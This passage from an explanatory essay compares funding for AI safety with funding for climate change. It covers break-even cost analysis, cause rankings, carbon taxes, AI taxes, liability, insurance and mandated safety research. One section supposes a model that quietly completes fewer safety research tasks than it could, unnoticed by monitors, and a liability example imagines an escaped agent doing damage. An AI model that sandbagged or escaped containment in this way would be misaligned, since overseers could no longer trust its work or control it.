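| US government AI research, 2025 | $3.3 billion | All non-defence research, mostly not on safety |
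| US private AI investment, 2024 | Over $109 billion | Private money for AI of every kind |
| US AI investment, 2026 | About $540 billion | Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.8 percent of GDP |

Raw totals show climate change getting about 20,000 times as much money as AI safety, but they overstate the gap because the climate figure includes the full price of electric cars, not just their extra cost over conventional ones. If a tenth of climate finance is extra cost, and AI safety spending has grown to $1 billion, the ratio is about 200. AI safety would still get only a tiny fraction of what people invest in AI.

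### What a climate dollar buys

Climate spending can be measured by the tonnes of carbon dioxide it avoids. In 2018 the economists Kenneth Gillingham and James Stock collected estimates of what different policies cost per tonne. Planting forests cost $1–10, a petrol tax $18–47, and subsidies for electric cars $350–640. At $40 a tonne, spending $10 billion avoids 250 million tonnes, worth about $15 billion at DICE's price of $59 a tonne. At $500 a tonne, the same spending avoids only 20 million tonnes, worth about $1.2 billion, though early subsidies can also make later purchases cheaper.

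Even emissions cuts can be hard to measure. Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed studies of projects that sell carbon credits, which let buyers claim emissions cuts made elsewhere. They estimated in 2024 that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions. But researchers could detect the shortfall, for example by comparing protected forests with similar unprotected ones.

Total spending is a poor guide to results. Abraham and colleagues think the world needs at least $6.2 trillion a year in climate finance by 2035. They expect growth to have slowed from 6 percent in 2024 to about 2.5 percent in 2025, a rate that would bring the total to only about $2.6 trillion a year by 2035. But some of the slowdown may reflect cheaper equipment, and if the price of a solar panel halves, the same money buys twice as many.

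AI safety has no unit of progress equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide. Researchers can count the faults they catch or the agents that fail to escape a test, but nobody knows how to convert those counts into a reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Second Thoughts notes that success may look like another year without an apocalypse, which people would also see if the money had achieved nothing.

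### Easy to pass and impossible to measure

An analyst who can't estimate the benefit of a precaution can still calculate how large that benefit must be to justify the cost. This is called break-even analysis. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, an American research organisation, used it in an October 2025 report on AI disasters ranging from industrial accidents to extinction. They asked what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their costs.

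Take a $10 billion programme to reduce the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, so the programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

$10 billion / $3.4 quadrillion = 1/340,000

or about 0.0003 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's threshold for the same sum was about 1 in 65,000, because they used a lower value of life, discounted the benefits and assumed that some people would survive.

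Almost any serious programme could plausibly pass this test, but nobody could confirm that it had. If the risk is 1 percent, reliably detecting the difference with a standard statistical test would require about 18 billion copies of the world with the programme and as many without it.

Smaller disasters are easier to study. The next table applies the same reasoning to a $10 billion programme, using round numbers for the losses:

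| Disaster | Loss from one disaster | What the programme must prevent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial accident | $5 billion | 2 accidents |
| Attack on the scale of September 11 | $100 billion | One-tenth of an attack |
| Extinction, counting only American lives | $3.4 quadrillion | 1/340,000 of an extinction |

Preventing two accidents is a demanding target, but officials could compare accident rates before and after the programme. For extinction, the target is tiny and officials would have no such rates to compare.

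Some precautions would be useful in ordinary failures as well as extreme ones. In a 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson recommends that operators of power grids and communications networks keep a way to run them without AI. Maintaining such a fallback costs money, but if it saves at least that much in ordinary failures, it is worth having even if no one knows how it affects the risk of extinction.

The low threshold also works against advocates of AI safety. A programme that raises the risk by more than 1 in 340,000 does more harm than its entire budget is worth, and some safety research could raise the risk because it also makes models more capable. The break-even test is a good reply to people who think $10 billion is obviously too much, but it can't show which $10 billion programme to choose or whether a particular one helps.

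### When a model does the research

Developers increasingly use AI models for safety research, which makes it even harder to tell what the money buys. Suppose a model quietly completes only 10 of every 100 safety research tasks when it could complete 15.

Each completed task then costs 50 percent more than it should. Worse, if the developer's monitors miss the problem, a funder could pay for poor research and believe it was good. A sensible funder would pay people to check a sample of the work and would not measure progress by the number of experiments.

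### How charities rank causes

A donor with a fixed sum needs to know how much good one more dollar would do on each problem, which economists call marginal cost-effectiveness. The average good done per dollar can be a poor guide, because the first million dollars spent on a problem may achieve far more than the last million.

80,000 Hours, a British charity that gives career advice, multiplies three factors to estimate how much good an extra dollar spent on a problem would do. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Solvability is how much of the problem would be solved by increasing resources by, say, 1 percent. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one more dollar, which is larger when few others are paying.

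80,000 Hours ranks AI well above climate change, mainly because it thinks AI is much more likely to cause extinction and far fewer people are working on it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also rated AI the greater risk, estimating a 1-in-10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI and a 1-in-1,000 chance from climate change.

If each doubling of yearly spending removes the same fraction of either risk, these numbers can imply that extra money does far more good in AI safety than in climate. Another $1 billion a year would raise climate spending by about 0.05 percent, or 0.0007 of a doubling. It would raise AI safety spending from $100 million to $1.1 billion, about 3.5 doublings. Since Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is also 100 times his estimate for climate change, the extra money would do about 500,000 times as much good in AI safety.

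That ratio is far too high to trust. With the adjusted spending totals of $200 billion and $1 billion, it falls to about 14,000. It falls further if the donor also counts people killed by warming that doesn't threaten civilization. The ratio also assumes that doubling the money does the same amount of good in both fields, which nobody has tested, and a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it. A climate donor can also look for neglected work within climate. Nearly 95 percent of mitigation money goes to energy, transport and buildings, according to Abraham and colleagues, while industry received only $29 billion in 2024 and waste $10 billion.

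AI safety spending is harder to justify when compared with global health spending. A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post pointed out that the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million at which US agencies value one. With $10 billion, those charities could save 2 million lives if they used the larger sum equally well. For a $10 billion AI programme to save as many lives in expectation, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points if only Americans count, or about 0.025 percentage points if everyone alive does. A programme can therefore easily pass a US cost-benefit test and still be a poor choice for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible.

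### Thorstad's criticisms

Many donors who favor AI safety reply that extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that they often exaggerate how much this adds. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he begins with a simple model in which each century of human life has value v, and the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

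v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries of life. If a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, its value is

f × v

The result doesn't depend on the risk r, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk was 20 percent or 1 percent. Each percentage point of safety is worth more when the risk is low, because survivors can then expect a longer future. Someone who thinks extinction is likely in every century therefore can't also assume that surviving this one secures a vast future.

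In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad adds that some calculations treat a cut in this century's risk as if it lowered the risk for all time, and that others leave out the chance that a different disaster will destroy humanity anyway.

The main reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is unusually high but will later fall very low, perhaps because people will learn to control AI or settle other planets. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in each later century, the future after this century is worth about 10,000 centuries. Cutting the present risk by a tenth is then worth 200 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20 percent. Even a donor who thinks this view has only a 1 percent chance of being true should value the cut at about two centuries.

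Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. Settling other planets, for example, might not protect people from a hostile AI that could follow them. The reply also depends on a small probability of a vast benefit, the kind of reasoning that leads critics to compare longtermism to Pascal's mugging.

He is right that people whose argument relies on a vast future need to defend the claim that the danger will pass. But his criticism doesn't affect the break-even case, which counts only Americans alive today. Even in his simple model, ten years of life for all humanity is a very large benefit.

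### Two good projects can make a bad pair

Separate calculations can also mislead when a government is considering several projects. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that each project can pass a cost-benefit test on its own even though the government should not carry out all of them.

In a hypothetical case, warming and AI would each cause a catastrophe that makes people much poorer but doesn't kill them. People would permanently give up 40 percent of their consumption to avert either one, and averting each costs 30 percent, so each project passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone.

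People who consume 100 units while facing both dangers would be equally happy with 60 units and only one danger, so averting one catastrophe is as good as multiplying their consumption by 100/60, or 1.67. In Martin and Pindyck's model, with a curvature of 2, the gains from averting different catastrophes are added together, so averting both is as good as multiplying consumption by 1 + 0.67 + 0.67, or 2.33.

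| Projects | Consumption left after paying | Multiplier | Equivalent consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| One | 70 | 1.67 | 117 |
| Both | 49 | 2.33 | 114 |

Averting one of the two catastrophes is best, though averting both is better than averting neither. Once people have averted the first, averting the second costs 30 percent of their remaining consumption but is worth only 29 percent. It is worth less because a world that has escaped one catastrophe is richer on average, and richer people suffer less when their consumption falls by a given percentage.

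The problem matters only for very large projects. A $10 billion programme costs about 0.03 percent of a year's US GDP and hardly changes the value of anything else. But a government considering spending Jones's 15.8 percent of GDP on AI safety would need to set that budget and its climate budget together. Martin and Pindyck's list of seven potential catastrophes included climate change, a deadly virus and nuclear terrorism, but not AI.

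Removing one extinction risk can make it slightly more worthwhile to remove another, because nobody benefits from surviving an AI catastrophe if a pandemic then kills everyone. But paying for the first project still makes people poorer and less willing to pay for the next.

### Carbon prices and clean-energy subsidies

A carbon price both raises money and cuts emissions. The World Bank estimated that carbon taxes and trading schemes covered about 28 percent of the world's emissions in 2025 and raised more than $100 billion for governments in 2024. In 2024, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined studies of 21 schemes and found that most had cut emissions by 5–21 percent, or 4–15 percent after a correction for unpublished studies.

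Companies pass much of the cost of a carbon price on to people who buy fuel and electricity. Poorer households often spend a larger share of their income on these, so they lose a larger share to the carbon price unless the government returns the money. Canada returned most of it, and many households got back more than they paid. The charge was still unpopular, and the government abolished it for consumers in 2025. In the United States, Congress has never adopted a national carbon price. Resources for the Future lists it among policies that would make people better off but have not been adopted.

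Subsidies are easier to pass because the cost is spread across all taxpayers and the recipients notice the benefit. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered American companies and households clean-energy subsidies that might have cost anywhere from hundreds of billions of dollars to a trillion, but Congress cut the law back three years later. Some of the money would have gone to people who were going to buy an electric car anyway. Subsidies also do nothing to discourage people from using more energy. Their great success was to help make solar power cheap, and the lower prices have outlasted many of the subsidies.

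AI safety has no such product to make cheap, so governments would have to keep funding it. They could still apply the political lesson by starting with grants for safety research, which cost any one group little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that AI companies underinvest in checking their systems and that philanthropy is too small to fill the gap.

### Taxing AI

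In his essay for Resources for the Future, Raimi suggests that the US government could apply a "token tax" if AI becomes enormously profitable. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies already charge by the token. The government could also tax AI chips. A 1 percent charge on the $540 billion of American AI investment expected this year would raise about $5.4 billion, more than 50 times estimated worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024.

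Developers would pay at first, then pass some of the cost on to customers. A chip tax would also fall on hospitals and weather forecasters whose use of AI endangers nobody. If only one country had the tax, some developers would build their data centres elsewhere.

A token tax would be useful mainly for the money it raised, because as a precaution it is much weaker than a carbon tax. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm wherever it comes from, but a million tokens of homework help do almost no harm, while a few thousand tokens of advice on making a pathogen could do a great deal. A company could also train a dangerous model without selling any tokens.

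Raimi would put some of that money into a permanent fund like those that Alaska and Norway built from oil revenue, an idea that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed. The fund would invest the money and spend the returns, so later generations would share the gains. This is a reasonable way to help people who lose their jobs to AI, but it is a slow way to pay for safety. If the government put in $5 billion a year and the fund earned 4 percent, after ten years it would hold about $60 billion and could spend $2.4 billion a year. People who expect a catastrophe within the decade should want to spend the tax revenue directly.

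### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, and the cost falls on its shareholders, its insurers and eventually its customers. Liability also gives the company a reason to take precautions that the government hasn't thought of. It works badly for the worst disasters, because the damages can exceed everything the company owns. If an AI system killed a million Americans, the loss would be $10 trillion at the usual value of $10 million per life. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, was worth just over $5 trillion in the spring.

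The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts also charge developers for near misses. Suppose an escaped agent does $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion. A court could order the developer to pay an extra $1 billion for the risk it took. This would make companies pay while they still can, but judges would need to estimate the kind of probability experts disagree about.

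Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to inspect AI developers. An insurer that charged less for better containment would also put a price on safety, which AI policy lacks. But insurers may refuse to cover risks they can't estimate. After September 11, 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed that the federal government would share the largest losses. The government now pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible after a major attack, up to a yearly limit for the whole programme.

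*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) calls on the federal government to have insurers price severe AI risks now, as they already do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The exercise would be cheap, and disagreements between insurers would be informative. A public guarantee for AI losses would be riskier, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses while developers kept the profits. The government could reduce that problem by charging developers for the guarantee and requiring safeguards in return.

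Insurance also doesn't fix weak links. RAND notes that a company may see little point in protecting its own systems if failures can spread from less careful companies connected to them. In early 2025, RAND researchers asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophe, and the experts were not very optimistic about most of them (RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*).

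### Making developers do the research

Governments could instead require developers to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for companies to devote at least a third of these budgets to safety and ethical use. The companies would pay for this, and their customers might get slower service or wait longer for better models. Unlike a tax, the requirement would leave the money with people who already have access to the most advanced systems.

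Voluntary pledges to devote a share of resources to safety have a poor record. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. A legal requirement could prevent a company from quietly dropping its promise, but officials would have to define safety research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but customers also pay for it, so a company might meet much of its quota with work it would have done anyway.
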